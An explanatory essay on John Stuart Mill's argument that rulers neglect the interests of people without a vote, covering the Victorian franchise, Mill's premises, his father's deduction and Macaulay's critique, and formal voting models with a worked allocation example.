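# Mill's argument that rulers neglect the interests of people without a vote

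## Who could vote in Mill's Britain and the terms of the argument

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) argued that people with no share in political power cannot rely on their rulers to look after their interests, even when the rulers mean well. This is the protective argument for the vote, which holds that a share of power protects the person who has it. When Mill wrote, Parliament made law for nearly 29 million people, most of whom had no part in choosing its members. His argument bears on who should have a vote, and on the harder question of whether anything else (a kindly ruler, a parent, a board of experts, a machine that predicts what people want) could do for a person what their own vote does.

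### The electorate in 1861

Voters chose only one of Parliament's two chambers, the House of Commons, and the rules about who held the right to vote, the franchise, dated from the Reform Act of 1832. *Who could vote?* (Salmon 2026) sets out dozens of conditions, which confused even leading politicians of the day. Under the main rules, a man in a borough, usually a town, could vote if he owned or rented a building worth at least £10 a year in rent, had held it for a year, and had paid his local taxes and a one-shilling fee. In a county, he needed to own freehold property worth 40 shillings (£2) a year or rent property, typically at £50 a year. The freehold did not have to be land, and men claimed county votes based on church pews, burial plots and shares in gasworks.

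Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?*, puts a £10 rent in 1847 at around £13,000 a year in 2025 money, so the £10 rule shut out most working men. Another rule removed any borough voter who had taken poor relief, the parish's support for the destitute, in the past year. Salmon notes that a man could in theory lose his vote for accepting even a free vaccination. The people most affected by how the parish treated its poor therefore lost their vote for the Parliament that wrote the poor laws.

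No woman could vote in parliamentary elections. The 1832 Act was the first statute to restrict the parliamentary electorate to "male persons". *Votes for women before and after 1832* (Salmon 2026) shows that before then, the obstacle for a propertied widow was mostly custom. A Suffolk sheriff who turned several widows away in 1640 admitted that the law might have allowed them to vote, but thought it dishonourable to use their votes in an election.

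Great Britain, excluding Ireland, had 1,069,889 registered electors at the 1859 election, according to Vision of Britain's *Great Britain Country (Dep) : Total Electorate*. The population of England, Scotland and Wales two years later was about 23 million, so fewer than one person in twenty was on the register. Spychal estimates that women and people under 21, none of whom could vote, made up roughly three-quarters of the population. The share of adult men who could vote is less certain. *Defining the Victorian Nation*, by Hall, McClelland and Rendall, gives just under one-sixth for England and Wales in 1861. Spychal's newer model gives up to one in five for England in 1847, but he calls this a maximum because a man with property in several constituencies appears on several registers. The share in England seems to have been between a sixth and a fifth. In Ireland it was at most one in thirteen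 in 1847, before Parliament rewrote the Irish voting rules in 1850.

The share of men who could vote varied widely between boroughs. The borough qualification was based on rent, so a man's chance of a vote depended on local property prices. In 1847 at most 9% of men in Stoke qualified as £10 householders, compared with 25% in Lambeth, in London. One man in sixteen could vote in the Welsh iron town of Merthyr Tydfil, but perhaps more than half could in Beverley, where older and looser qualifications had survived.

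Lord Palmerston, the prime minister in 1861, saw none of this as unjust. Hall and colleagues quote an 1864 memorandum in which he called the vote "not a Right but a Trust", which a "Selected few" exercise on behalf of everyone else. Mill's readers would have known this view well, and many of them held it.

Parliament widened the franchise in steps over the next seven decades. In 1867 it gave the vote to most male householders in the boroughs, and in 1884 it extended the same terms to the counties. About 40% of men still could not vote, according to UK Parliament's *Third Reform Act 1884*. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to women over 30 who met a property test, and in 1928 it gave women the vote on the same terms as men. Great Britain's register grew from 1.1 million names in 1865 to 28 million in 1929.

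### Mill and his book

Mill's father, James Mill, raised him to be a reformer. James Mill and his friend Jeremy Bentham were leading utilitarians, who judged actions and institutions by their effects on human happiness and counted each person's happiness equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, the younger Mill kept this doctrine but dropped some of the psychology that went with it. Bentham and James Mill tended to assume that people ultimately pursue only their own happiness. John Stuart Mill did not believe this, and the difference matters for an argument about how rulers behave.

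Mill, who wrote a book on representative government, spent his career helping to administer a country whose people elected nobody. He was an official of the East India Company, the trading company that had come to govern much of India, and left in 1858 when the British government took over its rule. The voters of Westminster elected him to the Commons in July 1865. The following June he presented the first mass petition for women's suffrage, signed by about 1,500 women (Rix, 2025, *'The first humble beginnings of an agitation'*). In May 1867 he moved to replace the word "man" with "person" in the government's reform bill, and lost by 196 votes to 75. He thought the motion might be the one thing of real importance he had done as an MP, and History of Parliament's *'The only really important public service I performed'* (2025) takes its title from that verdict.

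Mill published *Considerations* four years before he won a seat in Parliament. In the preface he explains that recent debates on parliamentary reform had convinced him that Conservatives and Liberals had both lost confidence in their own creeds and found nothing better. He wanted a doctrine that either party could adopt without giving up what it really valued. He presented the book mainly as a collection of principles he had been working towards for most of his life, and did not claim that much of it was new.

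*Considerations on Representative Government* has eighteen chapters. The early ones discuss what government is for and which form is best. Most of the later ones deal with practical matters, including the extension of the suffrage, the mode of voting and second chambers, and the last covers the government of dependencies such as India. The opening chapter asks whether a people can choose its form of government at all. Mill answers that it can if the people are willing to accept the system, able to keep it standing, and able to do what it requires of them. Elections can fail because voters don't meet the third condition. Where they sell their votes, or cast them on the orders of someone with a hold over them, Mill thought an election was no security against bad government and became "an additional wheel in its machinery".

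In the second chapter, Mill proposed to judge how good a government is by "its action upon men and by its action upon things". He offered this standard in place of the common view that governments exist to provide order and progress. He thought this division was muddled, since the same things serve both. An effective police force keeps the peace, and by making property safe it also gives people a reason to produce more.

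The action upon things, the easier test to grasp, is how well a government manages public business now, with whatever honesty and ability the population already has. Mill's example is a court system. No rules of procedure will produce justice if the witnesses lie and the judges take bribes, but with people of a given quality, public hearings and a sensible way of appointing judges will get much better results than a careless arrangement.

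Action upon men means a government's effect on the character of its people, whether it makes them more or less capable, honest and active. Mill thinks the two tests usually support each other, but he opens the third chapter with a case in which they conflict. He supposes, for the sake of argument, a perfectly good despot under whom the laws are wise, the courts fair and the taxes light. The people would have no decisions to make about their common affairs and so no reason to think about them, and he expects their minds and public spirit to wither. In a country at all advanced, he even calls a good despotism more harmful than a bad one, because it saps people's energies more.

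The protective argument belongs under the first test. It concerns how well rulers manage the affairs of people without a vote, and it could be right even if voting did nothing for anyone's character. This makes it easier to check, because there are records of laws and public spending. Mill had more trouble with the character test, because he believed that the institutions suited to improving a people depended on how advanced they already were. This belief underlies some of the exceptions he later made to his argument.

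### Interests, votes and reasons to act

A person's interests are whatever makes their life go better or worse. Their preferences are what they want, or would choose if someone asked. The two usually match, but not always. A family whose water comes through lead pipes has an interest in new pipes, but may not want them if nobody has told them about the lead. A baby has an interest in clean water but no opinion about how it is supplied. Someone can also badly want a loan that will ruin them.

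Because people's interests can differ from what they ask for, a ruler who grants every request may still leave the lead pipes in the ground. The same difference lets a ruler excuse ignoring every complaint by claiming to understand people's interests better than they do, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the claim is honest.

It helps to distinguish having a voice from having a vote, because many people in Victorian Britain had a voice but no vote. Tenants who can write to their landlord, or speak at a meeting he attends, have a voice, but he can still do as he likes. Tenants in a housing co-operative who elect the management committee have a vote, and can remove the committee. Mill himself used the words loosely. In an 1866 speech quoted in Liberty Fund's *J.S. Mill spoke in Parliament in favour of granting women the right...*, he asked for women to have "a voice in determining who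 shall be their rulers", by which he meant a vote.

The Chartists, a mass movement largely of working people, wanted the vote for all men. In 1842 they brought Parliament a petition with 3.3 million signatures, according to UK Parliament's *1842 and 1848 Chartist Petitions*. That was more than three times the number of registered electors in Great Britain. History of Parliament (2018) explains that the motion before the Commons was only to let the petitioners speak at the bar of the House. MPs rejected it by 287 votes to 49.

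Some people without votes could still influence how others voted. Until 1872 voters declared their choice in public, so others could press them about it. Salmon finds canvassers' notebooks with entries such as "wife says he will vote", and describes landladies and employers, including women, who directed the votes of men who depended on them. When Mill proposed his amendment in 1867, opponents argued that women already had the vote indirectly. There was some truth in this, but only people with a particular voter within reach had this kind of influence, and those with some hold over him had the most. A widow who lived alone in a rented room, with no lodgers or workmen, had no voter to pressure.

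One weakness of a vote is that it carries very little information. The winner cannot tell from a cross against a name why the voter put it there, or what local problems, such as bad drains, need fixing. The voter still has to speak, write or complain to explain these things.

The last distinction is between knowing what people need and having a reason to provide it. Lacking either is enough for a ruler to leave the need unmet. A landlord may know that the boiler is broken and still not mend it if his tenants have nowhere else to go. A candidate in a close race may be desperate to please the district's dairy farmers but have no idea what would help them.

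Mill discusses both rulers' knowledge and their motives. He points out that the good despot people imagine would have to be correctly informed about every branch of administration in every district, with no more hours in the day than a labourer. He describes the ideal public office as one where "the interest of the functionary is entirely coincident with his duty". He adds that no system can achieve this by itself, but that nobody will achieve it without one.

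Rulers may act out of affection or conscience, for pay, or because they are accountable, meaning that they must answer to certain people who can remove or penalise them. Bentham relied on accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that self-interested rulers would serve the public if the public could hold them to account, since the rulers' interests would then coincide with those of the governed. The encyclopedia adds that accountability does little good if rulers are skilled at deceiving the people they answer to. Mill saw a related limit, that publishing what officials do is useless if the public will not look at it.

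Accountability is also always to particular people. A company's directors answer to its shareholders, and only indirectly, if at all, to the people who live near its factory. In 1847, the MP for Merthyr Tydfil answered at the polls to no more than one in sixteen of the town's men. He may have known how the rest lived, and may have cared a great deal, but they could not vote him out.

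## What Mill argued and what each premise does

Mill never set out the protective argument step by step. Its parts lie in two chapters of *Considerations*, the third, on why representative government is the best form, and the eighth, on who should vote. In both places he mixes it with other arguments for the suffrage. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. People as a rule prefer themselves to others, and those close to them to those further off.
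2. Rulers have limited time, and spend it first on what they have to deal with.
3. Rulers have to consider the interests and wishes of people who can vote. Whether they consider anyone else's is up to them.
4. People who look at an interest from outside tend to see it differently from the people whose interest it is.
5. So the interests of any excluded group (people who must obey a government but have no vote in choosing it) are always in danger, because rulers may overlook or misjudge them.
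6. A share of political power reduces this danger.
7. It is wrong to leave people in this danger, except to prevent a greater evil.
8. So everyone should have a share of political power, unless excluding them prevents a greater evil.

Mill introduces the preference for oneself in chapter 3, where he calls each person the "only safe guardian of his own rights and interests". He presents this as a maxim of prudence that anyone able to run their own affairs already acts on. The maxim allows that other people sometimes help. A friend may look after your savings well for years, but you would still want to be able to take them back.

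The steps about rulers' time and about voters both come from one sentence in chapter 8. Mill writes that rulers must consider voters, but that with the excluded "it is in their option whether they will do so or not". He adds that even honest rulers are usually too busy with what they must do to think much about what they can safely ignore. The step about seeing differently is again from chapter 3. When a group's "natural defenders" are absent, rulers may overlook its interest or, if they do look at it, see it "with very different eyes".

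Mill mostly assumes that a share of power reduces the danger. He also argues little for the moral step, though it fits his utilitarianism, in which a danger to weavers matters as much as the same danger to landowners.

### Three ways to fail people without a vote

Rulers can deliberately sacrifice people's interests to benefit themselves or their own class, fail to get round to those interests, or consider them carefully but misjudge them. Suppose a town council answers only to homeowners and has to decide what to do about a playground on an estate where everyone rents. It could sell the land to keep the homeowners' taxes down. It could leave the swings broken for six years because every meeting runs out of time. Or it could replace the swings with a rose garden because it believes the tenants would like somewhere quiet to sit.

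Mill's argument does not depend on rulers deliberately sacrificing the interests of people without a vote. He thought Britain's governing classes had once intended to sacrifice the workers, and cited their long efforts to keep wages down by law. By 1861, in his view, they no longer intended this and willingly gave up money for the workers' benefit, if anything too lavishly. He doubted that any rulers in history had more sincerely wanted to do their duty by the poor.

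Mill accepts that Parliament is kind, which few campaigners for the vote would concede. This makes his argument much harder to answer, because an opponent can't rebut it by proving that Parliament is kind. In the council example, kindness rules out selling the playground, but it doesn't give the council more time to discuss the interests of people without a vote. Nor does it stop the council from misjudging what they want, since the rose garden was also meant kindly.

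Mill did not expect good will to last on its own, however. In chapter 6 he argues that people who hold power begin to give their own interests far more weight, and that flattery leads them to become "worshippers of themselves". In chapter 8 he adds that constitutions deserve trust only if they make rulers unable to misuse power, whatever the rulers intend. In his account, rulers might therefore still deliberately sacrifice the interests of people without a vote, though he did not accuse the Parliament of his day of doing so.

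### Parliament and strikes

Mill's main example is strikes. He asks whether Parliament, or almost any of its members, ever looks at a question "with the eyes of a working man". He doubted that even one leading member of either House questioned the belief that employers were entirely right about strikes and that the strikers' view was absurd. He thought that people who had studied the subject knew better, and that members would have to argue the point much less superficially if strikers could make themselves heard in Parliament.

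MPs held firm opinions about strikes but did not know the workers' side of the question. A strike means idle machines and late orders to a mill owner, but it may be a weaver's only way to get the owner to discuss wages at all. An MP who had spent his life among mill owners could think honestly about strikes for hours without ever coming across the weaver's reasons.

Mill says that the workers' view of such questions is sometimes just as near the truth as the employers', and that Parliament ought to listen to it with respect whether or not it is right.

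Five years later he returned to the example as an MP, when the government proposed to give the vote to more working men. In his speech of 13 April 1866 (*The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXVIII*), he asked whether any member knew working men's views of trade unions and strikes well enough to present them to the men's satisfaction. He thought that the member for Brighton might, and then doubted even that. He said that MPs who tried to correct workers' mistakes spoke to them as if they were babies and reasoned from premises that hardly any worker would accept. They failed to persuade a worker because "they do not know what is in his mind". He readily admitted that they had plenty of good will.

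This is thin evidence. Mill offers the testimony of a well-informed observer, but he names no debate on strikes and traces no bad law to MPs' ignorance of the workers' case. Robert Lowe, who opposed the bill, had already asked what practical good it would do and which measures a reformed House would pass that the existing one would not.

Mill declined to list the House's mistakes. He reasoned that MPs could change any law they saw was wrong, so a list would contain only things they thought were right and would only annoy them. He appealed to their fallibility instead. Each of us knows that some of our opinions are false but not which ones, because we would drop an opinion once we knew it was false. Sensible people therefore seek out others who are better placed to notice what they miss.

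Mill gave one small example, from that winter's cattle plague. Parliament had ordered the slaughter of infected animals and compensated the owners. Mill had argued in February that cattle owners as a class would recover their losses anyway, because a shortage of cattle would push up the price of meat. If local taxpayers compensated them as well, the owners would be paid twice, and the people who bought the meat would bear the cost. In April he suggested that the compensation would have been harder to arrange if the working classes had had representatives in the House, though he said he laid no stress on this. The case looks more like self-interest than misunderstanding, but landowners who had just lost their herds may not have been thinking about the price of beef in the towns.

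Mill also predicted that within a very few years of real working-class representation, every parish would have a local tax to fund schools open to all.

### James Mill's deduction and Macaulay's attack

Unlike his father, Mill was willing to grant that rulers have good intentions. James Mill published his case for representative government in 1820 and tried to derive all of it from human nature. The 1842 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica includes it under the title *Government*.

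James Mill starts from the premise that nature does not supply enough of what people want and that most of it takes labour to produce, so everyone has a motive to take things from anyone weaker. People set up governments to prevent this. But rulers have the same motive, and the powers of government make them stronger than everyone else, so they will take what they want unless something stops them. Mill concludes that the reasons for having a government are exactly the reasons for having safeguards against it.

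Mill thought the community as a whole was the only body that could not want to rob the community. But it cannot govern directly, because nobody would get any work done if everyone had to keep attending meetings, so it has to choose representatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill*, he relied on frequent elections and short terms to produce an "identity of interests" between representatives and voters. Representatives who will soon be ordinary citizens again have little to gain from bad laws.

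It also matters who chooses the representatives. In a passage that appears in the Online Library of Liberty's *James Mill on the “sinister interests” of those who wield political power*, James Mill imagines one man choosing all of them, and reasons that this man will pick people who serve him. Bentham and both Mills called an interest sinister if it conflicted with the good of the whole community. James Mill's remedy was a wide franchise, although he left out women on the ground that their fathers and husbands shared their interests.

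James Mill also considered the objection that a king is only one thief, and might take less than many would. He replied that rulers' desire for power over what other people do has no limit. A king, he argued, will always want more people to obey him, and to obey him more exactly. He will get some of that obedience by granting favours, funded by plunder, and the rest by terror.

In March 1829 the Whig essayist Thomas Babington Macaulay mocked this in an article reprinted in *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays*. Several hundred absolute princes had reigned in Europe over the previous two centuries, and Macaulay asked whether even one had kept his subjects in the extreme terror and poverty that the theory predicted. James Mill had mentioned that the Danes, under an absolute king, had as good a government as any people in Europe. Mill concluded from such cases that experience was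 divided and that the question had to be answered by deduction from human nature. Macaulay objected that this amounted to believing a theory because a fact contradicted it.

Macaulay then used James Mill's own method to prove that rulers never harm their people. Rulers avoid whatever causes them pain. The people's bad opinion causes rulers pain, a premise Macaulay took from another of James Mill's essays, and people think badly of anyone who hurts them. So no ruler will do anything that hurts the people. Nobody was meant to believe this conclusion, but a method that can prove both that kings always plunder and that they never do is not much use.

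The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his main charge as a dilemma. The supposed law that people always act from self-interest is either trivially true or plainly false. If self-interest covers anything a person might want, then a nurse who works through an epidemic and a thief who robs her house are both acting from self-interest, and a law that fits both of them can't be used to predict what a king will do. If self-interest means only wealth, comfort and power, the law can be used to make predictions, but the nurse is a counterexample.

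James Mill never answered Macaulay by name. He restated his position, with a good deal of abuse, in a reply to another critic, Sir James Mackintosh. His son thought he should have said that he was arguing for parliamentary reform, not writing a scientific treatise. According to the encyclopedia, James Mill could not consistently have used this defence, because he believed that worthwhile reforms could rest only on a scientific theory of politics.

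John Stuart Mill's version avoids most of Macaulay's attack because it assumes much less. He rejects universal selfishness and claims only that people usually favour themselves and those close to them, and he teases conservatives who find even this too cynical. If people ever stopped doing so, he says, communism would be the only defensible form of society. He then adds that his case does not depend even on this claim. A ruler with no selfish preferences would still have limited time and only one point of view, so people without votes would still be in some danger, though partiality increases it.

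He also dropped another of his father's assumptions. According to Liberty Matters' *Professor Peart's Mill*, James Mill assumed that each person is the best judge of his own interests, and perhaps the only one. His son thought that workers were sometimes wrong about what would help them. In his version of the argument, they need to be in the discussion because they notice things that others miss, even if they also make mistakes.

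John Stuart Mill's premises are weaker than his father's, and so is his conclusion. James Mill concluded that unchecked rulers will plunder, so one decent king in Denmark is a problem for his argument. His son concluded only that the interests of the excluded are in danger, which a decent king does not refute. But no single case could refute that claim, so it has to be tested against many. If the younger Mill is right, we would expect governments on average to give excluded groups less than they give voters with similar needs, and to treat those groups better once they have the vote.

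In chapter 3, Mill compares free states with the despotisms of the same period, such as the Greek cities with the Persian provinces, and Switzerland, Holland and England with Austria. He finds the free states richer and more just, but admits that they extended their freedom to only part of the community. The comparison suggests that it is better to live in a state where some of the people control the government than in one where none of them do. It does not test the protective argument, because it provides little evidence of how the free states treated the people they left out.

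### Motive and knowledge

The claim that rulers can ignore non-voters is purely about incentives, so it could be true even of rulers who understood every excluded group perfectly. The claim about "different eyes" is partly about understanding. In the strikes example, the MP has the time and good will but does not know how the dispute looks to a weaver.

An MP may also have reasons not to find out whether strikers are right. One who owns a mill would lose money if they were. In chapter 6 Mill says that most people cannot be relied on to resist a plausible argument that makes their class's interest look like justice. Telling such an MP more about weavers might change his mind, or it might only help him improve his objections.

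In his 1866 speech, Mill argued both that every class knows some things better than other people do and that it has special interests nobody else protects as well as it does. He wanted workers' representatives in the Commons "to stimulate our zeal, as well as to inform us by their experience".

The two purposes need different remedies. If MPs only lack knowledge, they need someone in Parliament who has it, and it hardly matters how that person got there. Mill's own example of lawyers and merchants shows this. They were not a majority in any constituency, but successful ones got into Parliament through wealth or social position and spoke for their professions as well as if voters had elected them to do so.

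The Spectator of 21 April 1866 defended class representation almost entirely on grounds of knowledge. It argued that the different classes really had the same interests, and that representation would combine what each class knew. Landowners and merchants had come to understand each other in this way since 1832, it said, and workers and the middle class could do the same. The historian Edward Beesly objected in a letter that if Parliament needed only information, the number of members representing a class would not matter. Mill and his fellow MP Henry Fawcett could then represent the working class as well as eighty or ninety members who shared their views. The Spectator of 28 April called this objection ingenious but not very strong.

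Beesly had a better point than the paper allowed. The House can learn about strikes from two well-informed MPs, a petition or a public inquiry, but an MP can listen politely and then do nothing, without any consequence for himself. Mill needs the premise about incentives to get from "Parliament should hear the workers" to "the workers should have votes". The premise about knowledge instead explains how rulers who are kind and try hard can still get things badly wrong.

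The incentive premise, as Mill states it in chapter 8, is too simple. Rulers cannot always ignore people without votes, because those people can riot. Mill acknowledges in chapter 6 that fear of resistance can give rulers a reason to restrain themselves. In 1866 he told MPs that their great reforms, including the repeal of the corn laws, which had taxed imported grain, had probably saved the country from a violent upheaval. He was less impressed by what they had done beyond repealing Parliament's own bad laws, since they had hardly begun to deal with ignorance, poverty and disease. Fear of a riot may lead rulers to repeal a hated tax, but it does little to help them run a school.

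Rulers can sometimes ignore voters' interests too. MPs had just learned, to their surprise, that working men made up 26% of the borough electorate. Mill replied that these voters were spread so thinly that they might be outvoted everywhere.

### A voice, but not an equal one

If the argument works, everyone should have some political power, except people whose exclusion prevents a greater evil. It does not follow that everyone should have the same amount, which Mill calls "a totally different proposition". He wanted to give extra votes to the better educated. When two people share a business and disagree, he says, both should have a say, but the wiser one's opinion may deserve more weight. The protective argument does not settle whether he was right, because it requires only that each group has enough power to make rulers worse off if they ignore it. How much power that takes will vary from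 case to case.

In his 1866 speech, Mill imagined that 200 of the 658 members of the Commons truly represented the workers. A majority was 330, so these members would need another 130 votes, nearly a third of the remaining 458, to pass anything. Mill thought that if they persuaded that many members from other classes, they were probably right. He wanted workers to have enough seats to force a real argument, but not enough to pass measures without persuading other members.

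The same reasoning applies to whoever holds power, including a majority. In chapter 6 Mill asks whether a white majority would treat a black minority justly, or a Protestant majority a Catholic minority, and thinks it unlikely. He also feared that if manual workers controlled Parliament, they might make the rich pay an unfair share of taxes.

Mill claims that people without votes lack security, because even rulers who treat them well are free to stop. The argument does not show that rulers will certainly neglect them. Some rulers will treat them well, as Mill thought Parliament was trying to do.

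### The all-seeing despot and the argument from character

Mill's example of a perfectly good despot shows the limits of the protective argument most clearly. Mill says this ruler would also have to be "all-seeing", and he thinks the job is so demanding that hardly anyone would agree to do it. But he grants, for the sake of argument, that such a despot could exist and produce good results.

Having granted all this, Mill objects that the people will become passive, not that the despot will neglect anyone. They will think about their material interests and, once the despot has provided for those, about the amusements of private life.

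The protective argument therefore gives no reason to reject this ruler. It applies to rulers whose good will or attention is in doubt, and Mill assumes that this one has both. He also grants that the despot performs all his duties intelligently and well. That rules out serious misjudgment, even though the knowledge Mill describes is about courts, taxes and officials, and a despot with only that knowledge might not see a strike as a weaver sees it. The same would hold for an AI system in the despot's place, if its good will were equally certain.

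Real subjects cannot assume that their ruler is good. Mill says that for every despot who occasionally reforms an abuse, there are ninety-nine who only create abuses. He also imagines a despot who allows a free press and elected councils. The people would have many of the benefits of freedom, but they would know that the despot could take them away at any moment.

Mill's objection to the perfect despot is a separate argument about character. He contrasts active people, who try to change their circumstances, with passive people, who put up with them, and he thinks that nearly all human improvement comes from the active. Sharing in power makes people more active, while those without a share have to "plead from outside the door". Even small public duties help, because they make people weigh interests other than their own. His examples are the popular juries and assembly of ancient Athens, and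 the English shopkeepers who served on juries and in parish offices. Jury service could broaden a shopkeeper's mind without giving him any power over his MP.

Chapter 8 adds that political discussion teaches a labourer with a narrow routine how distant events affect his life. Mill compares a labourer without a vote to a spectator at a trial, where the lawyers address the jury. The protective argument does not depend on this educational benefit. Mill denied that women should live under domestic authority, but he argued that even if they should, they would still need the vote to protect them from its abuse. He says people need political rights "in order that they may not be misgoverned".

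Mill has two further arguments that are easy to confuse with the protective one. The first, about self-reliance, is that a society prospers more when more of its people put their energies into improving their own lives. Farmers who drain their own fields do better than farmers who wait for an official to do it, even a well-meaning one. The second, about respect, is that if the state can make a man pay taxes, fight and obey, it owes him an explanation and should ask for his consent. Others degrade him when they take unlimited power over his life without consulting him, even if he does not notice. This objection also applies to the perfect despot, who consults nobody.

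Protection depends on character in one way. Mill says in chapter 3 that people's interests are secure only when they are able and "habitually disposed" to stand up for them. The vote provides some of the ability but not the habit. For example, a weaver who always votes as his employer advises gets little protection from the vote.

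## How a vote gives rulers a reason to act

Mill mostly assumed that a vote would protect the person who cast it. Economists and political scientists have since tried to work out how. If a street floods whenever it rains, the mayor may mend the drains because she fears losing the next election, or a challenger may promise to mend them to win it. The residents may also help to elect one of their neighbours, who would mend the drains even if it won no votes.

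If voters select a neighbour who shares their interests, they don't need to threaten to vote her out. She also brings knowledge of flooding to the town hall, because water has come up through her own floor. But voters have to judge beforehand who really shares their interests, and people change once they hold office. Much of the theory therefore assumes that politicians care mainly about keeping their jobs.

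### The threat of removal

Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, built a model in which only the threat of removal gives politicians a reason to serve voters. He takes as his motto a Kansas farmer's question, "But what have you done for me lately?" He assumes that politicians all have the same abilities and the same selfish aims, so voters gain nothing by choosing carefully between them. Voters also can't hold politicians to campaign promises. They can only look at how well off they are and then keep the incumbent or dismiss her.

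In each term the incumbent first learns how favourable conditions are, and then decides how much effort to make. Voters see only the result, which is her effort multiplied by how favourable conditions are, and they re-elect her if it reaches a minimum they have set. She makes just enough effort to reach it. If conditions are so bad that this would take more effort than the office is worth to her, she makes no effort and accepts defeat. Voters therefore get nothing in bad years if they set the minimum too high, and little in any year if they set it too low. They can demand more when the office is worth more to the incumbent, but less in a two-party system, because a party that loses can expect to return to office soon.

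Ferejohn thought voters did best by holding incumbents to the same standard every year. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a mistake in his mathematics. He had overlooked that a lower standard later makes the job more worth keeping now, so the incumbent works harder early on. Voters therefore do best if they become more lenient over time. In one example, the chance of re-election starts at one half and rises towards about 68%. The threat of losing office still motivates the incumbent in the same way.

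Voters in this model can judge the mayor without understanding drainage, as long as they know that their floors are wet and blame her for it. Ferejohn cites the political scientist V. O. Key, who argued that politicians whom voters judge by results will use their own initiative when something unexpected happens. A mayor cannot learn what is wrong from the ballot papers, but if she fears that residents will vote her out, she has a reason to find out. In Mill's terms, an MP who needs weavers' votes has a reason to learn how a strike looks to a weaver.

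The threat works much less well when voters want different things. Suppose each voter judges the incumbent only by what he has received. The incumbent needs a bare majority, so she satisfies the voters who ask for least. Anyone she leaves out would have done better by asking for a little less, so voters undercut one another until she can win while giving them nothing. Ferejohn's remedy is for everyone to judge the incumbent by how the whole community has done, though he admits that voters will disagree about how to measure this.

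He did not model a wider franchise, but his results suggest that new voters would not necessarily gain from one. The incumbent has to look after them if the electorate agrees on a measure of success that includes them, but if people vote only on their own share, the newcomers and existing voters undercut one another.

### Competition for support

The best-known prediction about a wider franchise comes from Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*. The government in their model only taxes all earnings at the same rate and pays the money out in equal shares. The higher a person's income, the lower the tax rate he wants, so under majority rule the median voter, who has as many voters richer than him as poorer, decides the rate. He and the richer voters defeat any rate higher than he wants, and he and the poorer voters defeat any lower one.

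Suppose five people earn £10, £20, £30, £60 and £130 a week, an average of £50. A 10% tax, shared out equally, would give each of them £5. The person on £60 would pay £6 and so lose £1, while the person on £30 would pay £3 and gain £2. If only the richest three can vote, the median voter is the person on £60, and there is no tax. If all five can vote, the median voter is the person on £30, and the tax is adopted.

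The voter on £30 does not take everything, because people work less as taxes rise and there is less to share out. He raises the rate until

ȳ + t(dȳ/dt) = y_d

where ȳ is average income, t is the tax rate and y_d is his own income. The left side is what he gains from a slightly higher rate, allowing for the work that people stop doing (dȳ/dt is negative). The right side is the extra tax he pays.

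Meltzer and Richard predict that taxes and redistribution will rise when the vote spreads to poorer people, because the median voter becomes poorer. But the rise begins only once the median voter earns less than the average. Until then he wants no redistribution, so a reform that gives votes to the fairly well-off may leave taxes and redistribution unchanged.

The model captures only part of Mill's worry, because the payments go equally to everyone, with or without a vote. The person on £10 would gain from the tax even if he could not vote, as long as the median voter earned less than average. Real governments can favour voters over people without a vote, for example by mending the drains in one street but not in the next.

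*Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1987) models two parties that each promise to tax some groups and pay others. Voters care about the money, but also about other policies and the candidates, and the parties can only guess at those feelings. A party can't be sure of anyone's vote, but a better offer makes the vote more likely, an approach called probabilistic voting. Each party moves money to wherever an extra pound wins the most expected votes, until a pound would win the same number everywhere, and both parties end up making the same promises.

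When parties are unsure how each person will vote, every voter is worth something to both of them. If they knew exactly how everyone would vote, a party could take a little from one person, share it among all the others and win every vote but one. Its rival could then do the same to someone else, so any set of promises could be beaten.

Lindbeck and Weibull find that if no group leans more strongly towards a party than any other group does, the parties divide income just as an "omnipotent Benthamite government" would. They produce the greatest total happiness among voters, even though they don't care how happy anyone is. But a group without votes cannot add to a party's count, so parties that cared only about votes would give that group nothing and tax away whatever it had.

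Giving a group the vote gives parties a reason to court it. How much the group gets depends partly on how easily its members would switch parties, because both parties favour swing voters. If the poor lean towards one party and the rich towards the other, people in the middle can end up with the highest incomes.

Most models of this kind predict that governments will redistribute more to the poor when more of the poor vote. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, called the evidence for this prediction "mixed and puzzling". A later survey by Cantoni, Pons and Schäfer (2024), *Voting Rules, Turnout, and Economic Policies*, found ample evidence that very large extensions of the franchise changed policy, but little evidence about the effects of smaller reforms.

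### A ruler who knows what everyone needs

A small invented example separates the effect of a vote from the effects of kindness and knowledge. A ruler has 100 units of public money to divide between group A, which has 60 people with votes, and group B, which has 40 people without. The ruler knows exactly what everyone needs, and chooses the division that makes the sum of

n(v + a)ln(x)

over the two groups as large as possible. Here n is the number of people in a group and x is the total the group receives. The value of v is 1 for people with votes and 0 for people without, and a is the ruler's good will, which is the same towards everybody. The logarithm, ln, means that an extra unit does more good for a group that has little.

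The best division gives each group a share in proportion to n(v + a). With a little good will, say a = 0.1, group A counts for 60 × 1.1 = 66 and group B for 40 × 0.1 = 4. Group B gets 4/70 of the money, or about 5.7 units.

| Can group B vote? | Good will (a) | Units for A | Units for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| No | 0.1 | 94.3 | 5.7 |
| No | 1 | 75 | 25 |
| Yes | Any level | 60 | 40 |

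Good will narrows the gap only slowly. When a = 1, the ruler cares as much about people's welfare for its own sake as about the votes it brings in, but each person in group B still gets half as much as each person in group A. Even when a = 10, group B gets only 37.7 units. Once its members can vote, they get 40 units however much the ruler cares about their welfare for its own sake.

Knowledge does not enter into the division at all. The ruler understands group B perfectly in every row of the table. Suppose instead that the ruler misjudged what group B needed, so that half of anything spent on it went to waste. Since ln(x/2) is just ln(x) minus a constant, the best division would be the same, and group B would still get 5.7 units. Correcting the mistake would double the useful part of that money, which is well worth doing, but it would not bring group B any more of it. (This is exactly true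 only with logarithms. With a different curve the division could shift somewhat in either direction.)

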